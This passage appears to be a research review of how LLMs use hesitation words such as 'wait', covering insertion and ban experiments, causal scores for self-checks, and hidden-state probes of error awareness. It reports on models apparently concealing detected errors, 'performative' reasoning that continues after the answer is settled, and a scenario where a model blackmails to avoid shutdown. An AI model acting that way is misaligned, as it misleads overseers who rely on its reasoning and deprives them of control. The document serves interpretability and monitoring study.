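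The same study also gave models their own wrong answers, using only questions that every checkpoint of the same size had failed. With more pretraining, models became more likely to acknowledge an error after "Wait,", but their accuracy rose much less consistently. On trivia questions, the correlation with the logarithm of pretraining compute was 0.73 for acknowledgement and 0.09 for accuracy. Part of this gap comes from choosing questions the models couldn't answer, but it also shows that models can learn to say they were wrong well before they can correct the mistake.

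### Asking for a second attempt

D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro requested second attempts with a stronger prompt, in which the added line continued, "Let's think this through step by step." On MATH-500, their 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6% across all 320,000 pairs of answers. The gains were larger where the model had been most uncertain.

The second attempt turned 50,574 wrong answers into right ones and 23,500 right answers into wrong ones. That was about 23% of the originally wrong answers and about 23% of the originally right ones. Accuracy rose because the model had started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At the same rates, a model that was right more than about half the time would have lost accuracy by reconsidering everything.

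A second attempt could produce many of these changes without the word. If a model answers again under the same conditions, chance will turn some wrong answers right and some right answers wrong, in equal numbers on average. The crossword results look much like this, with 5,380 answers repaired and 5,004 spoiled. On mathematics, chance could account for about 23,500 changes in each direction, but not for the other 27,000 repairs.

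Those extra repairs may not come from "wait" either. The added line also included an instruction to think step by step, which has long been known to improve models' answers. If the second attempt could build on the first, the model also had more reasoning to use. A second attempt with only "Let's think this through step by step" would be the obvious control. The follow-up experiment varied the wording, but all three versions still included a request to reconsider.

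### Banning the words

*Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known removal study. Its method, NoWait, gives certain words such low scores that the model practically never picks them. The list has 17 entries, including "wait", "hmm", "alternatively", "check" and "verify". It also includes "but", "other", "now" and "any", so the method removes far more than expressions of doubt.

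They tested three large reasoning models on AMC 2023, an easier mathematics competition, and on two years of the AIME:

| Model and test | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, words banned | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, AMC 2023 | 91.3% | 95.5% | −30% |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 71.3% | −16% |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 66.7% | 68.0% | −31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, AMC 2023 | 90.0% | 96.0% | −28% |
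| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, AIME 2024 | 70.0% | 69.3% | −26% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, AIME 2025 | 59.3% | 62.7% | −23% |
| Qwen3-32B, AMC 2023 | 97.5% | 96.7% | −13% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 81.3% | 83.3% | −16% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 66.7% | 64.4% | −14% |

Removing the 17 words made the traces considerably shorter and hardly changed accuracy. Each AIME has only 30 problems, so the differences there amount to about one problem per run or less. Wang and colleagues also tried a prompt meant to make the models skip reasoning altogether. This was far more harmful, and QwQ-32B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell to 46.7%.

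The result didn't hold everywhere. On image questions, accuracy fell in all eight comparisons, by 0.1 to 7.3 points. The largest loss was on the EMMA-mini question set, where traces were 60% shorter. On hard mathematics, three smaller Qwen3 models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, lost more than 5 points on the 2024 AIME and more than 12 on the 2025 AIME.

Wang and colleagues attribute the smaller models' losses to distillation. They argue that these models had copied whole traces from a teacher and depended on the structure that words like "wait" provide, and that reinforcement learning had made the 32-billion-parameter model more robust. That is plausible, but the distilled models were also smaller, and a smaller model may be worse at finding another way to say something. Applying the same ban to a large distilled model would help separate the two explanations. Kou and colleagues also cite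 earlier work by Qian and colleagues in which suppressing such words lowered accuracy, and conclude that deletion alone can't establish what a marker does.

### Comparing hesitation words with ordinary words

Banning any word disturbs a model's writing, so a fair test also needs a ban on words unrelated to hesitation. In *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026) banned 35 reflection markers in R1-Distill-Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They then ran the models again with two control bans, one on randomly chosen words, such as "near" and "value", and one on words about as frequent as the markers.

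| Accuracy of one attempt | No ban | Markers banned | Random words banned | Equally frequent words banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, BIG-Bench Hard (puzzles) | 28.0% | 28.5% | 25.7% | 27.5% |
| 1.5B, MMLU-Pro (academic questions) | 7.7% | 8.9% | 8.8% | 8.2% |
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 15.1% | 10.1% | 7.3% | 10.0% |
| 1.5B, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 78.6% | 75.6% | 74.6% | 74.4% |
| 7B, BIG-Bench Hard | 63.7% | 66.0% | 61.5% | 64.9% |
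| 7B, MMLU-Pro | 38.7% | 41.5% | 39.0% | 39.4% |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 21.6% | 23.4% | 20.1% | 20.5% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 91.2% | 89.5% | 88.8% | 88.4% |

In all eight rows, banning markers did less harm, or more good, than either control. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that the markers have a specific role in organising reflection. A simpler reading is that removing them disrupts models less than removing words like "value", "total" and "first", which are ordinary parts of a calculation. The list of markers is also very broad, including "I", "we", "let", "using" and "assume", so the ban can't isolate the effect of expressing doubt.

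The gains over no ban may partly come from a length limit. Yu and colleagues cut off every response at 4,096 tokens, far less than these models often need. With no ban, the 7B model solved only 21.6% of the 2024 AIME problems, whereas Kang and colleagues measured about 52% for the same model. Under this limit, anything that shortens a trace can raise accuracy by letting the model finish. The limit may also hide the benefit of long re-checks, which could explain why the distilled 7B model didn't suffer the losses that Wang and colleagues found in distilled models on hard mathematics.

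Yu and colleagues also gave the models up to 16 attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. By this measure, the ban raised the 7B model's AIME score from 48.1% to 58.8%, and the researchers conclude that correct lines of reasoning had become easier to reach. The measure can mislead on the other tests. Most BIG-Bench Hard tasks are multiple choice, so a model that varies its guesses more is more likely to hit the right option at least once. The 1.5B model's score there rose from 64.5% to 81.3% when the researchers merely asked it to avoid the markers, which may reflect more varied guessing as much as better reasoning.

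Telling the model to avoid the words also did not reliably remove them. On MMLU-Pro, an instruction to avoid "wait" sometimes made the model write it more often.

### Checking without the word

Models banned from writing "wait" often keep checking their work. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-32B solves a pair of equations under the ban, rejects a root that doesn't fit, and substitutes its answer into both equations. Without the ban, it works through essentially the same algebra five times. The ban removed the repetition but not the useful check, though one example can't show how typical this is.

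Yu and colleagues measured this more systematically by having a language model classify the responses. When they banned the markers, almost all of the 7B model's reflective responses on GSM8K stayed reflective. In one response to a school problem, the model writes "There must be a mistake in my understanding", rereads the question, and changes its answer from 170 to 350. An overseer searching for "wait" would miss this revision, even though that sentence is a clearer sign of it than "wait" would have been.

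By contrast, when the 7B model was asked to avoid the markers, many of its responses on GSM8K contained no visible checking, and accuracy fell from 91.2% to 87.7%. The instruction also called for formal, objective language, so it may have discouraged checking as well as the marker words. Some checking may have continued without appearing in the text, but a text-only classifier can't detect that.

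These substitutions explain how adding "wait" can prompt a re-check even though the model can manage without the word. The word is one of several things that can lead a model to re-check. Removing it shows what happens when the model has to rely on the others, but not what the word did when it was available.

### Report, prompt or habit

The evidence is strongest for the prompt role, because inserted words changed what models did in several experiments, including after correct steps. But the effect is not automatic. Unless the first judge missed most of the revisions, the trained OLMo-3 usually continued after an inserted "Wait," without revising anything.

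Some "waits" are probably habits, since banning such words shortened traces on mathematics by up to about 30% with little loss of accuracy in the larger models. But many of the removed words probably prompted re-checks that only confirmed a correct answer. Removing a word that was purely a habit would leave the rest of the trace the same, and the bans changed the rest considerably.

Useless "waits" are also hard to identify in advance. Liu and colleagues shortened traces by blocking only low-probability "waits". Kou and colleagues tried a similar method on four models, blocking "wait" after steps where the model had been fairly certain what to write, but it failed the criteria they had set beforehand.

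Neither kind of edit provides much evidence about whether these words report errors. Inserted words appear whether or not there is an error, and a ban hides any report without changing the process that produces it. The results of both edits are compatible with the finding that OLMo-3's "wait" followed planted errors much more often than correct steps. Reporting an error and prompting another check may even support each other. If "wait" usually appears where something is wrong, it is useful for a model to treat its own "wait" as a cue to look again.

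A combined experiment could insert "Wait," and "Next," after matched right and wrong steps. Kou and colleagues used only right steps, and Shah and colleagues used only wrong reasoning. If "Wait," added many more re-checks after wrong steps than after right ones, the model would be responding to the error as well as the word. If it added the same number after both, the word alone would be enough to explain the re-checks.

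## Whether a written check affects the answer

A model can write a sound check and then ignore it. Suppose a trace gives 17 × 24 as 398 and continues, "Wait, 17 × 4 is 68, so the total is 408", but the model then answers 398. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, produced cases like this by changing the numbers in the steps before a self-check and then asking for the answer. The model sometimes followed its correct check and sometimes answered from the altered numbers. They call a step decorative if it looks like reasoning but has almost no causal effect on the answer.

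### Why altering the check is not enough

The obvious way to test a step is to alter it and see whether the answer changes. This works when the rest of the solution depends on the step. If an experimenter changes "17 × 4 = 68" to "17 × 4 = 66", a model that uses the step will answer 406.

Altering a written step to see whether the answer changes doesn't work for checks. Suppose a trace calculates 17 × 24 = 408, then checks the result by dividing 408 by 24 to get 17. If the experimenter changes the 17 in the check to 19, the earlier lines still contain 408, and the model will probably still give that answer. It may have ignored the check, or it may have used it but given more weight to the original calculation. A check of a correct result is redundant by design, so altering it may not change the answer even if the model used it.

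Zhao and colleagues describe this as the difference between "and" and "or". In their example, the task is to find the distance between the centres of a triangle's circumscribed and inscribed circles. One step finds the two radii, and another puts them into Euler's formula. The answer depends on both steps, so altering either one changes it. If the trace then calculates the same distance from coordinates, each method is enough by itself, and altering one leaves the other intact.

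### The True-Thinking Score

They therefore test each step twice. In the necessity test, they alter the step but leave the earlier steps intact. In the sufficiency test, they corrupt the earlier steps before altering the step, which shows whether it can support the answer without them.

Let $s$ be the step, $C$ the steps before it, and $s'$ and $C'$ their altered versions. Let $y^*$ be the answer the model gives after its full, unaltered trace. The True-Thinking Score is half the sum of the two absolute effects:

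$$\text{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\,|P(y^* \mid C, s) - P(y^* \mid C, s')| + |P(y^* \mid C', s) - P(y^* \mid C', s')|\,\Big)$$

Here is an invented example for a step that checks a correct result:

| Probability of the original answer | Check as written | Check altered | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier steps intact | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| Earlier steps corrupted | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.65 |

The necessity test alone gives 0.01, which makes the check look decorative. The full score is (0.01 + 0.65) / 2 = 0.33.

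To alter a step, the researchers shift its numbers by 1, 2 or 3 in either direction, or delete the step if it has no numbers. They then cut the trace off right after the step, add the words "The final result is", and measure how likely the model is to give $y^*$. Because the formula uses absolute values, a step that pushes the model away from its answer counts as much as one that supports it.

The formula also limits a check's score to at most 0.5 if altering the check has no effect while the earlier steps are intact, however much the model would rely on it otherwise. A score above 0.7 requires both effects to be above 0.4. The share of steps with very high scores is therefore weak evidence about redundant checks.

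### How often checks score near zero

Zhao and colleagues tested R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, R1-Distill-Llama-8B and a 1.5-billion-parameter Nemotron model. On AIME problems, the scores for the Qwen-based model's steps averaged about 0.03. Only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3, and 2.3% above 0.7. High and low scores alternated within traces, though later steps tended to score higher. Scores were distributed similarly on easier mathematics problems, which is some evidence against the idea that models rely more on their written steps when a problem is hard.

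About 12% of the Qwen-based model's self-verification steps and 21% of Nemotron's scored below 0.005. This supports the claim that some checks are decorative, but it doesn't show that most are. Low scores are common for steps of every kind, so it also doesn't show that checks are decorative more often than other steps.

In one printed example, the model has to find the side of an octagon cut from a square. It gets 10√2 − 10 ≈ 4.142 inches and rounds it to 4.14. It then writes "Wait, but let me compute" the same expression "more accurately", works it out to more decimal places, and gets 4.14 again. Every step of this check scored below 0.005.

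The method is least suited to the hesitation marker itself. A sentence such as "Wait, let me check that" contains no result. The researchers delete it and make the model answer at the point where the check would have begun, so the sentence is likely to score near zero even if it leads to a correction in the full trace. Checks that run over several sentences pose a related problem. When the researchers apply the sufficiency test to the last sentence of a check, they also corrupt the earlier ones, which are now part of the context. The check as a whole could therefore matter more than the score of any single sentence suggests.

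### Making a model use a check it ignored

Zhao and colleagues also tried steering, which means adding a direction to a model's hidden states while it runs. They computed the direction by averaging the hidden states of steps that scored at least 0.9 and subtracting the average for steps that scored 0. They added it to the hidden states of a chosen step, at one layer of the model.

The first steering test used cases where the model had answered correctly despite an altered step. If steering makes the model use that step, the answer should become wrong. On AMC problems, steering made the Qwen-based model's answer wrong in 55.0% of cases, while adding a random direction of the same size did so in 4.0%. The effect was weaker in the Llama-based model, at 17.6% compared with 3.5%.

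They also subtracted the direction in cases where an altered step had misled the model. This restored the Qwen-based model's correct answer 55.7% of the time on the AMC problems, but subtracting a random direction did so 26.9% of the time. For Nemotron on AIME, the figures were 91.2% and 76.5%. Much of the effect apparently comes from disturbing the altered step in any way.

The test most relevant to checking used cases where the earlier steps were wrong, the self-check was right, and the model still gave a wrong answer. Steering toward the check at the most effective layer recovered the correct answer in about 51% of these cases. In the recovered cases, the check contained enough information for a correct answer, and the model could use it after a small change to its hidden states. Because random directions did so well in the previous test, they would need to be tested here too for a fair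 estimate of the effect specific to steering toward the check.

It is less clear what the direction represents. A score of 0.9 requires both effects to be at least 0.8, so none of the steps that defined the "true thinking" end of the direction can have been a redundant check. Many may have just stated the result. In that case, steering might make the model copy a number from the chosen step, which would also recover the correct answer when that step is a correct check. Zhao and colleagues found that steering toward a step increased attention to its tokens by an average of 193%, which fits either reading. In their summary of the work, they say they don't know what conditions lead a model to use a step or ignore it.

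### Letting the trace continue

Resampling avoids forcing an early answer. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used it on 20 traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten hard mathematics problems. For each sentence, they let the model finish the trace 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from just before it, so that the model wrote something else there. They ignored replacements that meant nearly the same thing. The sentence's importance is the difference between the two sets of final answers:

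$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

Here $A$ is the final answer with sentence $S$ in place, $A'$ is the final answer when a different sentence $T$ replaces $S$, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the distributions of $A$ and $A'$ differ.

Calculations had the largest effect with forced answers, but sentences that stated plans or expressed uncertainty, including backtracking, mattered most with resampling. This makes sense because a plan often determines which calculations follow, but the answer isn't available until the model has done them. R1-Distill-Llama-8B showed a similar pattern.

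In one trace, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasons that five base-16 digits of four bits each make 20 bits. This is wrong because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which takes only three bits. The model's chance of eventually answering correctly declines over several sentences, then rises sharply at sentence 13, where it starts converting the number to decimal. The conversion gives 419,430, which has 19 binary digits. The model notices the conflict, re-checks its arithmetic, and explains that leading zeros don't count. Forcing the model to answer at sentence 13 doesn't reveal that sentence's importance, because the model hasn't done the conversion yet.

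Bogdan and colleagues classified routine self-checking separately from uncertainty and backtracking, and found it less important. They also excluded everything after the point where more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer, so many final confirmations would not have counted. This fits the earlier finding that most reflections after a first answer leave it unchanged.

The resampling also shows that markers can prompt checks that don't help. In another trace, the model counts how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number the pages of a 488-page book. It gets 89 instead of 90 because it counts 48 fours in the units place when there are 49. It then writes, "Wait, that seems quite a large difference." This sentence made each of several later checking sentences 25–32 percentage points more likely to appear, but the final answer was still wrong.

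### Judged and measured importance

A reader might hope to tell from the wording which checks matter. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested this by comparing judgements of a step's importance with its measured effect. They had the model continue 50 times from each point in a trace and recorded how often it reached the original final answer. A step's measured importance, which they call its advantage, is the change in that probability when the step is added:

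$$A(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t)$$

$V$ is the probability before step $a_t$, and $Q$ is the probability after it. A step counted as consequential if a statistical analysis gave at least a 95% chance that it had changed the probability by more than 0.1.

The researchers open with two self-checks from one geometry solution. "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup. Let me check again" had no effect. A later sentence, "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A", raised the probability from about 52% to 94% and led to the discovery of a sign error. The two sentences sound alike, and the researchers say they look equally important, but the later one names a specific place to look, which is a reasonable clue that it might matter more.

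Still, language models were poor at finding consequential steps from the text. The best of the four off-the-shelf judges scored about a ninth of the noise ceiling, which is the best score possible given the randomness in the measurements. On a separate set of problems, it scored about a sixth. Training models specifically for the task helped much more with traces that ended in a wrong answer than with those that ended in a right one. The table shows how many of the steps in the trained models' top 0.5% were consequential:

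| Traces by Qwen3-1.7B | Trained models | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Ending in a wrong answer | 55–60% | about 61% |
| Ending in a right answer | 8–16% | 72% |

Traces with wrong answers may be easier to judge partly because this model often made up an answer in the final step, which is easy to spot. On traces with correct answers, where the steps that affect the answer include real discoveries, the trained models missed most of what the measurements could detect. The traces in this comparison came from a small model with its reasoning mode switched off, so a judge might do better or worse on longer traces from a stronger model.

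Du and colleagues' measure shows whether a step improved on what the model was already likely to do, not whether the answer depended on that step. Suppose a model can reliably evaluate a logical expression but must work out one part of it along the way. That step is necessary but has no advantage, because the model would have done the same work in almost any continuation. Similarly, a model that checks its work every time could depend on its checks even though each one has an advantage near zero.

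### Does a flat effect mean a useless check?

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, studied steps that models write after apparently settling on an answer. They tested nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and estimated the settled answer from hidden states. They considered the objection that some of these steps might be real verification. In 314 traces with such steps, the settled answer never changed during them, and 90.1% of the steps barely changed its estimated probability. Replacing the text of these steps with other text left accuracy almost the same, while replacing nearby or random steps lowered it more.

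They conclude that useful verification is a less likely explanation, but these tests can't rule it out. The researchers chose the steps because the estimated probability hardly changed there, so the unchanged answer is unsurprising. Replacing a step while keeping the earlier reasoning also tests whether that step was necessary, so it would miss a check that correctly found no error. Cutting traces at these steps gave accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting at random steps. This is consistent with the model already having its answer, whether or not it would have acted on a failed check.

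Checks that do find something look more useful in *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which used language models to map how the steps in 1,260 reasoning traces refer to one another. The traces came from DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and gpt-oss-120B, all larger than the models Zhao and colleagues tested. Each trace had an average of 19.1 checks of a recent step and 6.1 of a complete answer. When a check of a recent step explicitly corrected it, 64% of the original statements were right, compared with 84% of the corrections. The corrections were also more likely to lead to a correct final answer (20% against 5%).

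Expressions of doubt were also related to errors. In mathematics and science problems, 78.1% of steps that the model commented on favourably were correct, compared with 66.2% after an uncertain comment and 45.6% after a negative one. These errors were the models' own, so the result is a useful addition to tests with planted errors. However, language models both labelled the comments and judged whether the steps were correct.

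A link in such a map means a later step appears to use an earlier one, which isn't the same as a causal effect. Lee and colleagues compared their map for QwQ-32B with scores from an experiment that blocks the model's attention to one step and measures the effect on later ones. The scores predicted the links little better than a rule that picked the nearest steps. The corrections seem to improve the written solution, but the study doesn't show what would have happened to the final answers without them.

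### Small effects and unnatural edits

The share of steps with large effects tends to be small in long traces. In Du and colleagues' measure, the changes over a whole trace add up to the final probability minus the initial one, which can't be more than 1. At most nine steps can therefore raise the probability by more than 0.1 each, unless other steps lower it, and nine steps are only 3% of a 300-step trace. For Qwen3-1.7B without its reasoning mode, Du and colleagues found that 1.8% of steps were consequential on their main test set. That would still be one or two steps in a trace of 50 to 100.

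Influence can also build up without any decisive step. When Qwen3-1.7B used its reasoning mode and ended with a wrong answer, it approached that answer gradually in 59% of cases and suddenly in 24%. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar build-up when R1-Distill-Qwen-14B received misleading hints on multiple-choice questions. The researchers took traces that followed a hint without mentioning it and gave the same model longer and longer portions of them, without the hint. The model became more likely to choose the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump. Across the full set of traces, "Wait" was 30% less common when the model had received a hint, so a bias can make the model hesitate less often even if no single sentence in the trace is decisive.

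A model's response to altered text may be weak evidence of how it handles an ordinary error. Shifting every number by up to 3 hardly affects a number like 419,430 but can make an exponent or coordinate absurd. It also introduces many unrelated errors, whereas a real trace may contain one mistake and later steps that follow consistently from it.

Macar and colleagues tested the effect of unnatural text in a scenario where a model may blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. They inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern and similar thoughts into its reasoning. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other traces had little effect on the decision. Sentences with similar meanings had much larger effects when the model generated them itself at that point, and in some cases they eliminated the blackmail. In mathematics, though, the model ignored handwritten sentences 9.2% of the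 time and its own resampled sentences 32.3% of the time. The objection may therefore be weaker for Zhao and colleagues' mathematics problems, although inserting a sentence differs from changing a number.

A model can also write a deleted thought again later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the thought no longer appeared, and counted the attempts. In the blackmail scenario, statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds and had almost no effect on the decision. Planning statements were harder to remove and affected the decision more. Re-checks need the same repeated resampling, because removing one check will seem harmless if the model checks again two lines later.

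Most of the direct causal evidence on math problems comes from models with at most 14 billion parameters. Larger models could rely less on written checks because they can do more of the work internally, or they could rely on them more because they are better at using the result of a check. The results from small models don't show which is more likely.

### Checks that would have caught an error

A check can be useful even when it changes nothing. Most re-checks have no error to repair, as in the earlier example of 1,000 problems, and in those cases a perfectly reliable check and one that checks nothing would both leave the answer unchanged. To tell them apart, a researcher has to see what happens when there is an error to find.

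The sufficiency test comes closest because it corrupts the earlier steps. But it keeps a check that the model wrote when those steps were correct. If the model had made the mistake itself, it might have written a different check that repeated the error, as in the earlier bookshelf problem, where the model confirmed a wrong count. A high score shows that the model would use a correct check if it had one, but doesn't show that it would have written one.

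A better experiment would plant a single error and let the model write its own check. When the check gives the right value, the researchers could have the model continue from two copies of the trace, one with the check intact and one with its result changed back to the wrong value. If the final answers differed, the check would have corrected the error and affected the answer. If they didn't, the researchers would still need to let the model finish each trace, in case it made the same correction again later.

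## Reading error and doubt from hidden states

The tests so far work on text, so they can only infer the second event in the chain, the internal signal that registers an error. Researchers can look for that signal directly with a probe, a small classifier they train to predict a property, such as "this answer is wrong", from a model's hidden states.

Suppose a model has just written 17 × 24 = 398. If a probe can distinguish the hidden states at that point from those after the correct answer, 408, then the hidden states contain information about the error before the model writes "wait". If the probe also works on traces without any phrases of doubt, then a confident trace doesn't show that the model lacked this information.

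### Training and testing a probe

Researchers first collect many traces and mark each one, or each answer within it, right or wrong. They run the model over the text and save its hidden state at a chosen layer and token. The simplest probe gives each number in that state a weight and turns the total into a probability:

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state. Training fits the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to the labels and leaves the model unchanged. Researchers then test the probe on new questions, usually by measuring its AUROC.

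A high score can have several uninteresting explanations, and each needs its own control:

| Possible explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The probe saw other traces for the same question in training | Keep all traces for a question on one side of the split |
| The probe works out the property for itself | Use a very simple probe |
| The visible text contains the same information | Train a classifier on the text alone |
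| The probe recognises hard questions | Predict from the question alone, or compare right and wrong attempts at the same question |

The first two controls are now routine. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses simple linear probes and splits its data by question because the states within one trace are strongly correlated. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports that a careless split inflated the results of an earlier paper on the same model. The last two controls matter more for error monitoring, but the best-known studies apply them only partly.

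### Whether an intermediate answer is right

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, studied five R1-Distill models and QwQ-32B on mathematics and logic problems. They split each trace wherever a paragraph contained a phrase such as "wait", "double-check" or "alternatively". Another language model marked the answer in each piece right or wrong, and the researchers trained a probe on the hidden state at the end of the piece.

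For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.84 on MATH, the collection that MATH-500 comes from. For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, it exceeded 0.9 on the AIME, though that test contained only 104 answers to 25 problems. The probes often transferred between sets of mathematics problems but did worse on logic. On logic puzzles, the Llama probe that Zhang and colleagues trained on school mathematics scored 0.56, compared with 0.67 for one trained on the puzzles.

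A weaker signal was present before the model wrote each answer, and it grew as the answer approached. Its accuracy peaked at 79%, which is hard to interpret because about 77% of the intermediate answers were correct, so always predicting "correct" would have done nearly as well.

The researchers split the traces so that most pieces end just before a paragraph that contains a marker, which means the probe reads the model's state shortly before it hesitates. On MATH, the Llama model gave about seven intermediate answers per trace, and most were right, so most of these markers came after a correct answer. The hidden states separated right answers from wrong ones, yet the model wrote a marker after both. This doesn't prove that the markers were unrelated to that information, because the method selects points where a marker came next. The model may have continued without a marker after many other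 correct answers.

Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to stop the Llama model once an answer looked right. This shortened its traces on MATH by 24% and barely changed accuracy (88.2%, against 88.6% without stopping). They conclude that models encode correctness but fail to use it. The shorter traces show that much of the later checking was unnecessary. But the result would be the same for a model that rechecked right answers less than wrong ones and still rechecked too often.

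### The claim that models conceal their errors

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, go further and argue that models detect their own errors and conceal them. They tested nine models, eight of which had no reasoning training. Their main example is Qwen2.5-3B on MATH-500:

| Predicting whether the trace is wrong | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe, after the full trace | 0.95 |
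| Probe, after the first step | 0.79 |
| Text classifier, after the first step | 0.59 |
| The model's own stated confidence | 0.67 |

When the researchers asked the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, its ratings averaged 4.87 on correct traces and 4.55 on wrong ones. They interpreted the 0.20 gap between the probe and the text classifier as a measure of the information missing from the model's text.

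The text classifier is too weak to support that conclusion. It uses TF-IDF, which weights words by how often they occur in a passage and how rare they are elsewhere, so it can't follow an argument or check arithmetic. In one printed example, the model has to work out a herd's weekly milk yield but multiplies the daily 260 litres by 30 instead of 7. The probe gives a 93% chance of error, while the model rates its confidence at 5. But anyone who reads that line of the model's text can see the mistake.

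Kirin shows how much the choice of reader matters. That study probed a small "looped" model, which runs the same layers several times for each token, on logic questions. It used the first 48 tokens of answers that had not yet stated a conclusion. The probe predicted success with an AUROC of 0.758 and a TF-IDF classifier managed 0.641, but a fine-tuned language model that read the same text reached 0.770. (This reader did much worse when Kirin changed how the answers were marked, but it matched the probe again on a second set of questions.)

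Yuan and colleagues' first-step result is also uncertain because it comes from 89 traces. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.63 to 0.84, so the true advantage over the text classifier could be small. The model's stated confidence predicted errors better than that classifier did, even though the researchers call it uninformative. However, the model gave this confidence only after finishing the trace.

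Concealment would also require a model that normally expresses doubt. Qwen2.5-3B hedged in at most 1% of traces, whether right or wrong, and its prompt called for numbered steps followed by an answer. Tsui's count of training data suggests a simpler explanation. The model may have hardly learned to express doubt, because the typical example in ordinary fine-tuning sets contains no correction markers. These results are therefore weak evidence about reasoning models that often write "wait".

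### A hard question or a bad attempt

A probe that predicts failure from the first step may be detecting how hard the question is, which also confounds comparisons of traces with and without revisions. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) finds that the hidden state at the end of a programming prompt already predicts whether the code will be correct. The model has written nothing at that point, so the prediction cannot come from detecting an error.

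Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, separates the two explanations with an identity. AUROC compares pairs of attempts, one right and one wrong. If a fraction $\lambda$ of those pairs are attempts at the same problem, then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

In a study with one attempt per problem, $\lambda$ is 0, so even a high score can't by itself show that the probe has detected anything about the attempt.

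Bulut rebuilt an earlier probing experiment with 128 MATH problems and 256 attempts at each by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. A probe on the hidden states after four tokens scored 0.849 across problems but 0.496, about chance, when ranking attempts at the same problem. In a separate collection of 192,315 traces from DeepSeek-R1, Bulut predicted each attempt's success from the results of the other attempts at that problem and scored 0.873 without reading the trace.

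Yuan and colleagues compared right and wrong traces for the same problem, but only for complete traces and with few problems. They tried 50 problems, and four ordinary models each produced both right and wrong traces on between 13 and 24 of them. In these models, wrong traces got higher error scores on average (0.48 against 0.28 for Qwen2.5-3B), though the difference for Qwen2.5-14B was very small. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the only reasoning model in the study, produced both on 14 problems, and its wrong traces scored slightly lower on average, which could easily be chance.

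Early hidden states do seem to contain some information about the attempt itself. In Kirin, the probe ranked a right answer above a wrong answer to the same logic question in 74% of 73 pairs. In a larger set, however, it ranked 76% of pairs correctly when the wrong answer was going to arrive sooner than the right one, but only 52% of the rest, so it may have detected haste rather than error. On school mathematics it ranked 53% of pairs correctly, which is consistent with guessing.

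In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test on models that do hesitate, Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters in reasoning mode. Their probe read complete traces and predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A text classifier with eleven features, including the frequency of verification and backtracking sentences, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. Reading hidden states was therefore only slightly better than using a crude description of the text. The study doesn't show how much the hesitation sentences contributed to the text classifier's performance.

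It also tested whether a probe could find where a trace went wrong. The researchers let the model continue from many points in each failed trace and looked for the step after which it almost never recovered. No single probe located this step more accurately than a rule that guessed a late step from the length of the trace. With the larger model, the main probe rated 81% of the traces ruined by such a step as at least 50% likely to be right. Its estimate did tend to dip at the fatal step, so the hidden states contained some information about it. If the model has no better signal than these probes found, it could become more hesitant when a trace is going badly but would have little basis for choosing which line to re-check.

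### Answers that settle before the text shows them

A probe can also track which answer a model is heading for, right or wrong. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used this to look for "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing as if it were undecided after its answer has settled. They gave DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B multiple-choice questions from two sets. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall, while GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science. At successive points in each trace, they tried to predict the model's final choice in three ways:

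- **Attention probe:** a classifier that learns which tokens matter and combines their hidden states.
- **Forced early answer:** the researchers cut the trace short and made the model choose at once.
- **Text monitor:** another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the trace so far and named the choice it pointed to, or answered "N/A".

In its simplest form, an attention probe scores each token's hidden state $h_t$ against a learned vector $q$ and classifies the weighted average:

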